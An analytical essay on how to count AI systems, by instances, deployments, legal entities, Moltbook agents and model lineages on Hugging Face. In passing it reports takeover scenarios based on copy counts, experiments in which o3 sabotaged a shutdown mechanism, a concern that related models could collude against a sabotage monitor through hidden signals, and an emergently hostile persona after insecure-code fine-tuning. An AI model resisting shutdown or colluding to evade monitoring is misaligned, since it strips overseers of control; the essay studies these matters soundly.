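In October, Li and Bye (2026) summarised Epoch AI's largest estimate so far in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye used projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to the GB300, a powerful recent chip, manufacturers could make. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents that one such chip could run at once. By "agent" they mean one continuously running session of a model, which makes it an instance rather than a deployment.

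Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Claude Fable 5 is at the low end, with 30 to 60 million. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, the same chips could support 1.9 billion, the upper bound of the estimate.

The estimate assumes that the memory ships as projected and that the chips are installed. Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay installation. The estimate also assumes that all of the hardware runs agents, although developers need some of it to train new models. If a fifth of the hardware ran agents, the range for frontier models would fall to 6–34 million.

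To estimate revenue, Li and Bye themselves use a fifth of the compute. If that share served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. The chips could therefore support far more agents than customers are on course to pay for, unless demand grows faster or prices fall. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be a glut.

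### Speed, model choice and working hours

The choice of model alone changes the figure by a factor of 30 to 60, as the gap between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. The required speed matters too, because a set of chips can serve many agents slowly or fewer agents quickly, so the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis fixes the speed before counting agents. Its test for DeepSeek V4 Pro has three levels of 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second for each agent, with limits of 10, 5 and 3 seconds respectively on the wait for the first token. The result is the largest number of agents that a system can keep running at a given level. At the fastest level, NVIDIA, which sells both systems, reports that in the best case its GB300 runs 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the previous generation, the H200.

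Speed has the same effect on a count that starts from actual use. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT wrote about 4 billion messages a day and assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message. At 20 tokens per second, a message takes 200 seconds to write, so about 9 million messages would be in progress at a typical moment. At 180 tokens per second, users would get the same answers sooner, and the count would fall to one ninth, or about 1 million.

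Some figures count workers instead of instances. Stewart says that the 30 to 170 million frontier agents would supply as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent counts as roughly 4.2 workers. For the cheap model, the same conversion turns 1.9 billion agents into 8 billion workers. Li and Bye caution that the conversion accounts only for hours. Agents can work much faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

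Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025 tried to measure the work itself. It put GPT-5's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day, then divided this by the tokens that would make up one person's working day. The answer depends heavily on how one defines that day:

| What one worker's day amounts to | "Digital workers" at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, from the speed of human thought over eight hours | 80 million |
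| 0.8 to 8 million tokens, from what GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people a known time | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's compute by a rough figure for a human brain's computing power and got about 100,000. All of these estimates are for the same chips and apply only to tasks the AI can do. None of them is the number of conversations GPT-5 was holding. A researcher who took N for humans from a census and N for AI from the table would be comparing people with units of work.

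Shiller projects the future population in two ways, from chip production and efficiency and from how quickly people might adopt digital minds for particular uses. Together, the projections suggest that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, but the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and some projections reach that level much sooner. This isn't quite an instance count either, because Shiller counts digital minds by the roles they fill. A companion that someone talks to for an hour each evening counts as one digital mind all day, though it uses an instance for an hour at most.

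### Copy counts in takeover scenarios

Writers who warn that AI could seize power from humans often base their argument on how many copies could run. In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could be dangerous without being much cleverer than people if there were enough of them. He wrote that whoever built the first human-level system could use the computing power used to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

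The scenario AI 2027, in which AIs take control in one of two endings, has far fewer copies. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 percent of its compute. Each would think 50 times as fast as a human, at 500 words per second. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, which closes much of the gap with Karnofsky's figure. But speed and number aren't fully interchangeable. One fast copy can finish a long proof sooner than fifty slow ones if each step depends on the last, while the fifty can hold more conversations at once.

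In a 2023 report on how quickly AI might advance, Davidson uses the same division and gets much larger numbers. In one hypothetical year, the world can perform 10³⁷ operations and uses a tenth of them to run AIs that improve AI software. If each AI needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, there would be about 3 trillion of them, several hundred for every person alive.

### Instances as members of a population

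The best argument for counting instances is that they do the work and use chip time, power and memory, unlike a weight file on a disk. The memory an instance needs grows with the length of its conversation. When SemiAnalysis compared two chips on the same model, the one with 50 percent more memory could do more work. Estimates of how much paid work AIs are doing, or how much electricity they will need, should therefore start with instances and their speed. A data centre can run only a limited number of instances, at least for a given model and speed, much as Harper and White's plots could support only a limited number of ryegrass shoots.

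But most of these estimates give only a ceiling. Epoch AI's 30 to 170 million is the number of agents the chips could run, so it estimates the carrying capacity K. The actual population N depends on how many agents people want to run, and it could be far smaller. K itself depends on the assumed size of one AI as well as the hardware, since it is an amount of compute divided by that size. Lo and Zhao make this assumption explicit by defining an instance as a set amount of compute. In the other estimates it is easy to overlook because the result looks like a head count.

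Reproduction is also a problem, because users and software start most instances. Li measures how fast the capacity to run agents is growing in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, but that growth comes from chip factories and engineers. Some instances start others, as when an agent splits a job among several helpers. The helpers normally stop when the job is done, and they leave descendants only if they pass something lasting, such as instructions or stored memory, to later instances. An agent that keeps its instructions or memory this way can continue for months, even though each of its instances runs for only a few minutes.

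## Counting deployments

A deployment is what remains of an agent when none of its instances is running. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents, much of the deployment is a folder of text files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several files the owner can edit, such as SOUL.md and USER.md, and an optional memory file that carries information between sessions. Another file stores the agent's name, avatar and tone of voice (*How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, 2026). The rest of the deployment is the accounts the agent can use, its permissions, and the person or company that owns it.

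The number of deployments can stay the same while the number of instances rises and falls. An agent might run thirty instances on a busy afternoon and none overnight, but its files and accounts remain, and the next message starts it again. The agent also outlasts any single conversation, because a new one can start with the same memory. It doesn't depend on one weight set either. An OpenClaw agent can run on Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral or DeepSeek, and its owner can switch between them and keep its files.

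### Three test cases

The differences show up when someone copies or alters an agent:

| What happens | Running instances | Deployments | Weight sets in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant starts seventeen copies of itself for one job | 1 becomes 18 | 1 | 1 |
| An owner moves an agent to a new model | 1 ends, another starts | 1 | 1 replaces another |
| An owner copies an agent with its full memory and gives the copy its own accounts | 1 becomes 2 | 1 becomes 2 | 1 |

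The seventeen helpers don't count as separate deployments because they use the assistant's accounts, act for the same owner and stop when the job is done. If one of them got its own account and memory file and kept running afterwards, it would be a second deployment.

A new model may interpret the same instructions quite differently, so an agent's behaviour can change sharply without any birth or death in the population. Arbel and colleagues compare the gradual replacement of all an agent's parts to the ship of Theseus. There is no agreed point at which the old agent ends. Measuring how long agents last requires such a point, but counting them on a given day doesn't, because there is one agent either way.

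Copying an agent with its memory is the hardest case. The two sets of files are identical at first, so nothing in them shows which is the original. There are two deployments because each now writes its own memory and uses its own accounts. If both shared one memory and the same accounts, they would be one deployment on two machines. A backup that nobody runs doesn't count, because no message or schedule will start it. Copying is the closest a deployment comes to reproduction, since the copy inherits instructions and memories that affect its behavior, although the owner usually makes the copy rather than the agent.

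### Counting by goals

Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks that the law faces when an AI does harm. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human who may have to answer for it, which doesn't require knowing how many AIs were involved. Thick identity divides AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues would count these units, rather than files and accounts, to decide how many agents there are.

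They think the law needs both. If a Walmart employee murdered people, it would be odd if a court could hold only Walmart liable, because the employee was in a much better position to prevent the killings. Owners of AI agents likewise can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. The law could deter harmful actions by penalizing the agent itself, for instance by confiscating money it needs for its goals, but that works only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

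Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose only their goals change, so that both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Then Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law now has to punish both, as if they were one agent.

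By this rule, the assistant and its seventeen copies count as one agent if their only goal is a faster connection, whichever of them achieves it, and as eighteen if each has the goal of achieving it itself. A small difference in instructions may be enough to make copies count as separate agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, and admit that it is hard to say whether they would cooperate or compete. This rule can also group instances differently from a count by deployment, since two agents with different owners may share a goal and the parts of a single agent may not.

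Goals are hard to observe. As Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. They cite 2025 experiments in which Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models to allow a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. They may be right, but a more dramatic prompt could change a model's behaviour for other reasons, and a census would need much firmer evidence.

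### Creating a countable unit by law

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the problem with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Named humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public registry would list every A-corp, so counting them would only require counting the entries.

Control within an A-corp depends on cryptographic keys. The owner gives a master key to one or more AIs, which can issue limited permissions to others. In the slow internet example, one copy of the assistant might receive permission to inspect the network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the permission against the registry and doesn't need to know which copy is using it, or whether the same copy used it yesterday. Anything done with a valid permission legally counts as an act of the A-corp.

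The registry would list companies, but Arbel and colleagues want to find agents with coherent goals. They expect the two to converge for two reasons, neither of which requires outsiders to know what the AIs want. First, an AI that holds the master key needs the company's money and computing power for its own goals, so it has an incentive to share control only with AIs that want the same things. Second, if it chooses badly, the company's resources will be wasted, and a company that can't pay for computing power stops operating.

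This is an ingenious solution, but the convergence would take time, and a registry would always include new companies that competition had not yet tested. Even a mature A-corp might employ AIs with goals quite different from its own and restrict their permissions. The number of companies could therefore be well below the number of agents as Arbel and colleagues define them.

It could also be far above, if owners or AIs registered a new company for every task. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that registration and start-up capital cost money and that splitting up gets in the way of a company's work. They note that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But they also favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have put into the company. That gives owners a reason to put each risky activity in a separate company, and Arbel and colleagues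 themselves mention people who hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. A government could discourage this with higher fees or capital requirements, so the size of the AI population would depend partly on the price of registering.

The count would miss agents that avoid registration. Arbel and colleagues expect many to do so if registration is voluntary, because some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They want the law eventually to require registration for agents that act in public. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also want societies to create an "individual" that they can punish, without first settling whether an AI is conscious or rational. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that can vary by context. If so, the number of legal individuals could also vary, for example between questions about contracts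 and questions about damages.

### How many agents were on Moltbook?

Counts of agents can differ widely in practice, as they did for Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents. It opened in late January 2026 and within days was advertising 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then discovered that anyone could read the site's database, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reports only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million agents, and by 3 March the site's own counter had reached 2,852,409.

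Much of the gap between agents and owners comes from how the site registered accounts. It didn't limit how many accounts someone could create or check that an "agent" was an AI. According to The Daily Wire, Gal Nagli of Wiz had registered about 500,000 of the 1.5 million accounts. Without those, the ratio falls from 88 agents per owner to about 59. Even 59 isn't the number of agents a typical owner had, because linking an agent to a human was optional, as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes.

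The number of owners is also uncertain. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 X accounts that owned agents, close to Wiz's figure. But 31 percent of these accounts had no followers, which suggests that some people had opened accounts just for this purpose, perhaps several each. The study also found that 31 percent of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups with numbered variants of the same name. The largest group, "coalition_node", had 167 members. Some of the shared names may be coincidences, since 125 agents had a variant of "Gpt".

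Most registered agents never did anything visible. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 different agents in 61 days of data ending 29 March, about 6 percent of the number on the site's counter early that month. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found a similar number, roughly 185,000 active agents, in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026).

These are the best available figures for deployments on Moltbook, but they omit agents that worked for their owners elsewhere and never posted, and they include some accounts operated by people. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* could not determine which accounts were autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that none was fully autonomous, because the owner's files determine what an agent believes and which topics it takes up. Such agents still count as deployments, since an owner's instructions are part of what makes a deployment.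 But an account through which a human posts with a script may have no AI behind it.

Very little is known about the models these agents ran on. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) searched the posts of 10,465 agents in the site's introduction forums for the names of models. It classed 1,014 agents as Claude, 82 as Gemini and 35 as GPT, while 6,696, or 64 percent, gave no indication of their model. An agent may mention Claude but run on another model. The search terms also included "OpenClaw", which is a framework, not a model. Even a correct match wouldn't identify a weight set, because Claude is a family of several models.

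Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March. In MediaPost's *Meta Moltbook Acquisition Teases Fully Automated Future*, Meta's head of AI product, Vishal Shah, describes a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners", which is roughly what Wiz had found missing. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of billions of the company's Muse agents working together in a network. If every customer has one such agent, the number of deployments will follow the number of customers, however many instances each agent runs.

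### What an identifier attaches to

A reliable census of agents would need identifiers that are harder to obtain than a Moltbook account. Researchers have proposed several kinds, mostly to help investigators trace harm, and the proposals differ in what the identifiers are attached to.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attach an identifier to each instance, which for them is roughly one user's chat session. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and links to its maintenance history. A user account would be too coarse, because one user's sessions can behave very differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one. Under their rules for copying and merging, an agent that runs for a year could collect thousands of identifiers. Asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. So does copying a session for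 another user or combining two sessions, because the originals can continue alongside the result.

Other proposals identify a unit closer to the deployment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let someone restrict only the agent causing harm, as an operating system can restrict a single process. It also warns that identifiers could be stolen. Moltbook's exposed database contained a login token for every registered agent, so anyone who found it could have posted as any of them. An A-corp's master key could also be stolen, which would put the company's assets at risk.

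*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one service or organisation, from global ones that work anywhere on the internet. With local identifiers alone, an agent that uses ten services could appear in ten registers, and adding up the registers would count it ten times. A global identifier that maps to the local ones would prevent this.

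Chan and colleagues' scheme allows a census taker to count units other than chat sessions. An identifier can link a session to the instances it descends from and, where the stakes justify it, to the user. With those links, an investigator could group the seventeen helpers under the assistant that started them. The identifier can also record which model version was running, so that someone who finds a fault in one session can look for it in every other session that used that version.

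## Counting weight sets and model lineages

Anyone tracing a flaw in a model's weights needs to know how many weight sets there are, and can't find out by counting stored files. A company that installs one model in forty data centres has at least forty weight files but only one weight set. A developer can also replace a file's contents with retrained weights and keep the file name, so the same name refers first to one weight set and then to another.

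Training also makes it unclear where one model ends and another begins. It adjusts the weights after every step, so a run of a million steps produces a million weight sets, of which developers save a few as checkpoints. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map in which each point is a model at one moment in its training. Most people would call all the checkpoints from one run a single model at different stages.

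### Rules of sameness

The LessWrong essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes two rules for comparing weights. Under "parameter identity", two models are the same only if all their weights match. Under "pretrain identity", they are the same if they come from the same pretraining run, even if developers later trained them for different jobs. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Under an intermediate rule, a compressed model would still count as the same model, and only further training or merging would produce a new one.

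| What someone makes | What carries over | New if any weight differs? | New if someone trained or merged it? | New if the pretraining run differs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | Every weight | No | No | No |
| A compressed version | The approximate value of each weight | Yes | No | No |
| The original plus a small adapter | Every original weight, with a correction added | Yes | Yes | No |
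| A fine-tune | The architecture and most of what the model learned | Yes | Yes | No |
| A merge of two fine-tunes of one model | A blend of both parents' weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model trained from scratch on another's outputs | Some of the other's behaviour, none of its weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, each weight can have only 16 values, and the file shrinks to about 13.5 gigabytes. Nobody can recover the original weights from the smaller file, but the model usually answers much as it did before. If any difference in the weights makes a new individual, then 4-bit, 5-bit and 8-bit versions add three members to the population, even though none of them has had any further training.

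Under that rule, a short script could also turn one weight set into thousands. Horwitz and colleagues point out that reordering the units inside a layer of a network doesn't affect what the network computes. It does change the list of numbers, so each new order would count as another weight set.

An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them. In LoRA, a common method, the program computes with W + BA instead of W, where W is a large grid of weights and B and A are two thin ones. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A B of 4,096 by 16 and an A of 16 by 4,096 together hold 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. A company can keep W in memory and switch adapters between customers, or it can add BA to W once and store the result as a full-sized file. The calculation is essentially the same either way, so the count shouldn't depend on the company's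 choice. An adapted model somewhat resembles a grafted apple tree, which *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) uses as an example of one tree with two sets of genes.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on another's outputs. How the pretraining rule classes the student depends on its starting weights. A student that starts from random weights has its own pretraining run, but many students start as finished models. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed Qwen3.5-9B-DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF, presumably a Qwen model that someone had trained on text from a DeepSeek model. If so, the rule classes it as Qwen because its weights descend from Qwen, even though some of its behavior comes from DeepSeek.

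*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* is mainly about collusion. Suppose a company fine-tunes one model to write code and another from the same base to check the code for sabotage. We would count two AIs if we compared all their weights, but one if we compared their pretraining runs. The essay treats the shared run as important because models with a common training history are more likely to have the same hidden goals and may find it easier to exchange signals that humans miss. It also describes rules that don't depend on weights. If Claude and GPT took turns in a game and their developers trained both on a joint score, the two models would count as one AI by shared reward but two by any rule in the table.

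### Three million repositories

The *Models* page of Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. This is a count of repositories, the pages to which people upload models. Two repositories can hold identical weights, and one repository can hold the same model compressed in several ways. Closed models such as Claude are missing because their developers don't publish the weights.

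Few of these repositories get much use. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of the year. At the end of that period there were 2.96 million model repositories. About 86 percent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and about 44,000 (1.5 percent) accounted for more than 99 percent of all downloads.

The number of base models, meaning models that don't derive from another, among the 3.2 million is much harder to determine. In May 2026 Hugging Face added a filter that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and compressed version, but its announcement, *Filter Models page by Base Models only*, gives no total. A total would be hard to interpret because uploaders decide whether to name a model's parent, and Hugging Face doesn't check. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60 percent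 of models on the site document no parentage. If that share still holds, about 1.9 million models have no declared parent. Some are base models and others are derivatives whose uploaders left the field blank, and a filter that relies on declarations presumably can't separate them.

Epoch AI applies a much stricter rule in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It counts distinct pretraining runs. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two count as one model. Epoch AI also limits its main dataset to notable models, those that are highly cited, costly to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. By this standard, developers produced 70 base models in 2023. Continuing the trend gives 88 for 2025 and 155 for 2030. These are yearly figures and Hugging Face's is a running total, but even ten years of notable base models would come to fewer than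 a thousand.

The count depends heavily on whether it includes only notable models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and only 156 of them were notable. Its projections depend just as heavily on the training compute threshold. The first model it estimated to be above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its median projection for 2030 is 235 models above that threshold, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

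### Family trees and inherited traits

Uploaders declare enough links between models to draw large family trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and connected each derivative to its declared parent. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members in five generations. The base model's 18 children are 5 fine-tunes and 13 compressed versions. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. The base model's children add 18 individuals to the population if any change in the weights counts, 5 if compression doesn't count, and none if we count only pretraining runs.

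Most trees are shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. They left merges out of this count, so each fine-tune has one parent. The figures therefore imply that about 21 percent of fine-tunes come from another fine-tune and 6 percent have a great-grandparent. When other kinds of derivative are included, some models are nearly 40 generations from the start of their tree.

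Laufer and colleagues also compared models' metadata, such as licence, languages and task, to see whether models inherit traits. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, which random mutation wouldn't produce. If each child independently changed a tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90 percent with its parent, but two siblings would share only 81 percent, plus a few chance matches. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes tend to go in the same direction. For example, fine-tunes often drop the parent's other languages and keep English, and licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive. About 15 percent of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and 23 percent had a different task.

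These traits are labels, though. An uploader can change a licence without changing the weights, and two models with the same labels can behave quite differently. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent itself lacks, and this may explain part of the resemblance. The written descriptions of models show the same pattern, but software produces many of them. About 30 percent of derivatives have descriptions containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The study is good evidence that developers adapt models in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about what passes from one weight set to the next.

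Other researchers look at the weights themselves, partly to fill in the ancestry that uploaders leave out. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructed a family graph of more than 500 models this way. Similar weights suggest that two models are related, and upload times suggest which came first, but the science blogger manlius notes that two very similar models need not be parent and child.

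Bin Adil and Aamir can even work out the recipe of a merged model. They take a fixed sample of weights from each model as its fingerprint. Most merging methods average the parents' weights, at least approximately, so the merged fingerprint is the same average of the parents' fingerprints:

f(merge) = w · f(A) + (1 − w) · f(B)

If a sampled weight is 0.20 in model A, 0.60 in model B and 0.32 in the merge, then w, A's share of the merge, is 0.7. In real merges, different weights give different values of w, so Bin Adil and Aamir find the w that best fits the whole sample. In one test against a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. Their public family graph covers 55 models, a very small fraction of the models on Hugging Face.

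### Brands, merges and overlapping lineages

Brand names are a poor guide to lineages, since a lineage includes only a weight set and its descendants. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models. Many of them don't descend from one another. Laufer and colleagues put Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B in separate families because each is its own base model.

Models from different brands can also share a lineage. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the first seven months of 2026, American organisations adapted most of their open models with over 100 billion weights from Chinese models. The chip maker AMD published more than 200 new repositories in that time, but no original base model of that size.

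The number of Qwen derivatives is uncertain. Alibaba told Fortune in August that there were more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes a figure of 151,448 from Hugging Face's own report that month. Alibaba may have counted models on other sites or more distant descendants. By the end of November the number on Hugging Face had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's autumn report.

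Lineages also overlap, which is a more basic difficulty. Every weight set with a descendant starts its own lineage within any larger lineage it belongs to. If each model has at most one parent, we can avoid double counting by counting only the lineages that start from base models. This no longer works once models are merged, because a merged model can belong to two base models' lineages.

An example population has seven weight sets. A and E are base models from separate pretraining runs. Developers fine-tune A to make B and C, and fine-tune E to make F. Someone merges C and F into M. A company trains a small model, S, from scratch on M's outputs.

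| Where we cut the network | Units | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Between any two different weight sets | 7 | A, B, C, E, F, M and S |
| At each pretraining run | 3 | A's lineage (A, B, C, M), E's lineage (E, F, M) and S |
| Wherever no weights pass from one model to another | 2 | A, B, C, E, F and M together; S |
| Wherever neither weights nor training text pass between models | 1 | All seven |

The three lineages in the second row have 4, 3 and 1 members, which adds up to 8 because M appears twice. We could assign M to the parent that contributed more of its weights, but the choice would still be arbitrary for an even blend.

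Merging models from different pretraining runs is harder than merging two fine-tunes of one base, because corresponding units may be in different positions. But merges already make real family records more tangled than a tree, since a merged model has more than one parent. Horwitz and colleagues mapped part of Hugging Face, about 63,000 models in 28 connected groups. If every group were a tree, the map would have 28 fewer links than models. Instead it has more than 65,000 links, roughly 2,000 extra, as we would expect if some models have several parents. Merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models, and almost a third of the mapped models are in the single group that contains the large language models. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are rare compared with other derivatives, but they warn that if merging becomes more popular, nearly every model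 on the site could end up in one connected group. A count of groups would then fall towards one while the number of models kept rising.

Distillation is harder to trace. M's weights contain evidence of C and F, but S has no weights from any of the others, so a fingerprint can't show that M was its teacher. Investigators would have to rely on the company's records or on similarities in how the two models behave. For this reason, the definition used here leaves S out of M's lineage, although S may have got most of its skills from M.

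### A new stem or a new offspring?

Launching another copy of a model adds an instance but leaves the number of weight sets unchanged. Botanists face a similar problem with aspens. They disagree about whether a new stem is growth or reproduction, and there is a good case for each answer.

The argument that starting new instances is growth rather than reproduction begins with Janzen's view that a genetically identical copy only enlarges an existing individual. On that view, a weight set with a million running instances would be one very large AI. Godfrey-Smith's marks of reproduction also support treating new instances as growth. An instance has the complete weights from the beginning and doesn't change them, so it doesn't start afresh as an oak does from a single cell in an acorn. Fine-tuning is closer to reproduction, since its changes reach every instance launched from the new weight set.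 Instances also resemble the cells of an animal's body that never become eggs or sperm, because they carry out the model's tasks but normally don't affect the weights of later models. The exception is when developers train a new model on text that instances have written.

The argument for treating copying as reproduction is that copies can have separate futures. A company that downloads an open model can fine-tune it, or keep using it after the original developer withdraws it. One model can also replace another through copying alone. Suppose that model A runs on 1,000 servers and model B on 9,000, and that a year later the numbers have reversed. Someone who regards the two weight sets as two individuals, and copying as their growth, will record no change in the population, although A has taken over most of the machines. Godfrey-Smith uses two strains of bacteria to make the same point about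 Janzen's view.

Each argument fits a different kind of copying. Starting an instance on the developer's own servers is like adding a short-lived stem to Pando. Giving the weights to a new owner is more like planting a cutting from Pando elsewhere, since the cutting has the same genes but can survive if the parent grove dies. A fine-tune is the nearest thing to a seed. A model of competition for chips should therefore count copies, and a model of how AI traits change from one generation to the next should count new weight sets.

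Even new weight sets reproduce unevenly. In Horwitz and colleagues' atlas, 79 percent of models have siblings but no recorded descendants. Figures for Qwen also suggest that most derivatives have no derivatives of their own. According to the report that Constellation Research quotes, developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, the total grew by more than a third. If derivatives produced further derivatives at a constant rate, daily additions should also have grown by more than a third, but 210 is only 17 percent more than 180. Developers seem to keep building on Alibaba's original models, which makes the process look more like steady production than breeding.

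### Copy clans and superorganisms

Before large language models existed, two writers proposed treating all copies of one original as a unit. Both were thinking about emulations, computer programs that would reproduce the workings of a particular human brain.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Employers would copy the most productive people many times, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand humans or fewer. The descendants of one human form a copy clan. Members know how the others think, so a clan could vouch for them and share risks among them, as families and firms do for people. Hanson also describes "spurs", copies made for a short task that end or retire when they finish it. If an em economy had a trillion ems in a thousand clans, there would be a billion times as many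 ems as clans.

Carl Shulman's 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* examines when a group of related emulations would act as a unit. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. For instance, a copy might accept deletion after finishing its job because its relatives would carry on. Such superorganisms could coordinate well enough to solve problems that separate individuals cannot, but the same ability could help them override human values.

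The number of clans can differ from the number of superorganisms. A clan is defined by ancestry alone, so two ems copied from the same person belong to the same clan even if they have become enemies. Whether a group is a superorganism depends on how its members behave, so one clan could contain several superorganisms or none. Today's leading models have different weights but learn from overlapping data in similar ways, and Kulveit suggests that they may sometimes act as a loosely coordinated "superorganism", which would be a single unit containing many lineages.

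An emulated person, or em, would form memories as it worked, so two copies of one person would slowly grow apart. New instances of a language model all start from the same point, so the instances of one weight set are more uniform at the start than a clan of ems. But unlike an em, which begins with one person's character, a weight set can support many different characters.

### Many characters in one weight set

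Kulveit argues that the same weights could support a helpful, polite character called Claude and a sneaky one called "Fraud". A user can produce smaller changes by telling a model that it is a wise squirrel in a fairy tale. Kulveit also thinks developers could fine-tune a different model to take on an existing character with reasonable fidelity, given enough examples of how that character talks and acts. The closest human parallel he can find is the tulku, a Tibetan lama recognised in childhood as the reincarnation of an earlier one and raised as the same person. He says that if a developer keeps updating a model but preserves its name and character, it may be natural to treat the whole series as one individual.

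Beckmann and Butlin define a persona more precisely, as a stable, recognisable profile of behaviour that can be interpreted as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The fairy-tale squirrel may not qualify, because a model can play a role without settling into a stable profile. The helpful assistant does qualify, and so does an "evil" persona that researchers found by accident. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model began to express hostility to humans and recommend violence. It gave misaligned answers to half of the test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on insecure code can't have taught the model villainous views on politics or dinner guests, so the material for that persona must already have been in the weights.

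In one experiment, researchers asked three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. Four directions of variation accounted for 70 percent of the differences between roles in Gemma 2. The same share took 8 directions in Qwen 3 and 19 in Llama 3.3, very few compared with the thousands available. This suggests that characters have an orderly structure inside a model.

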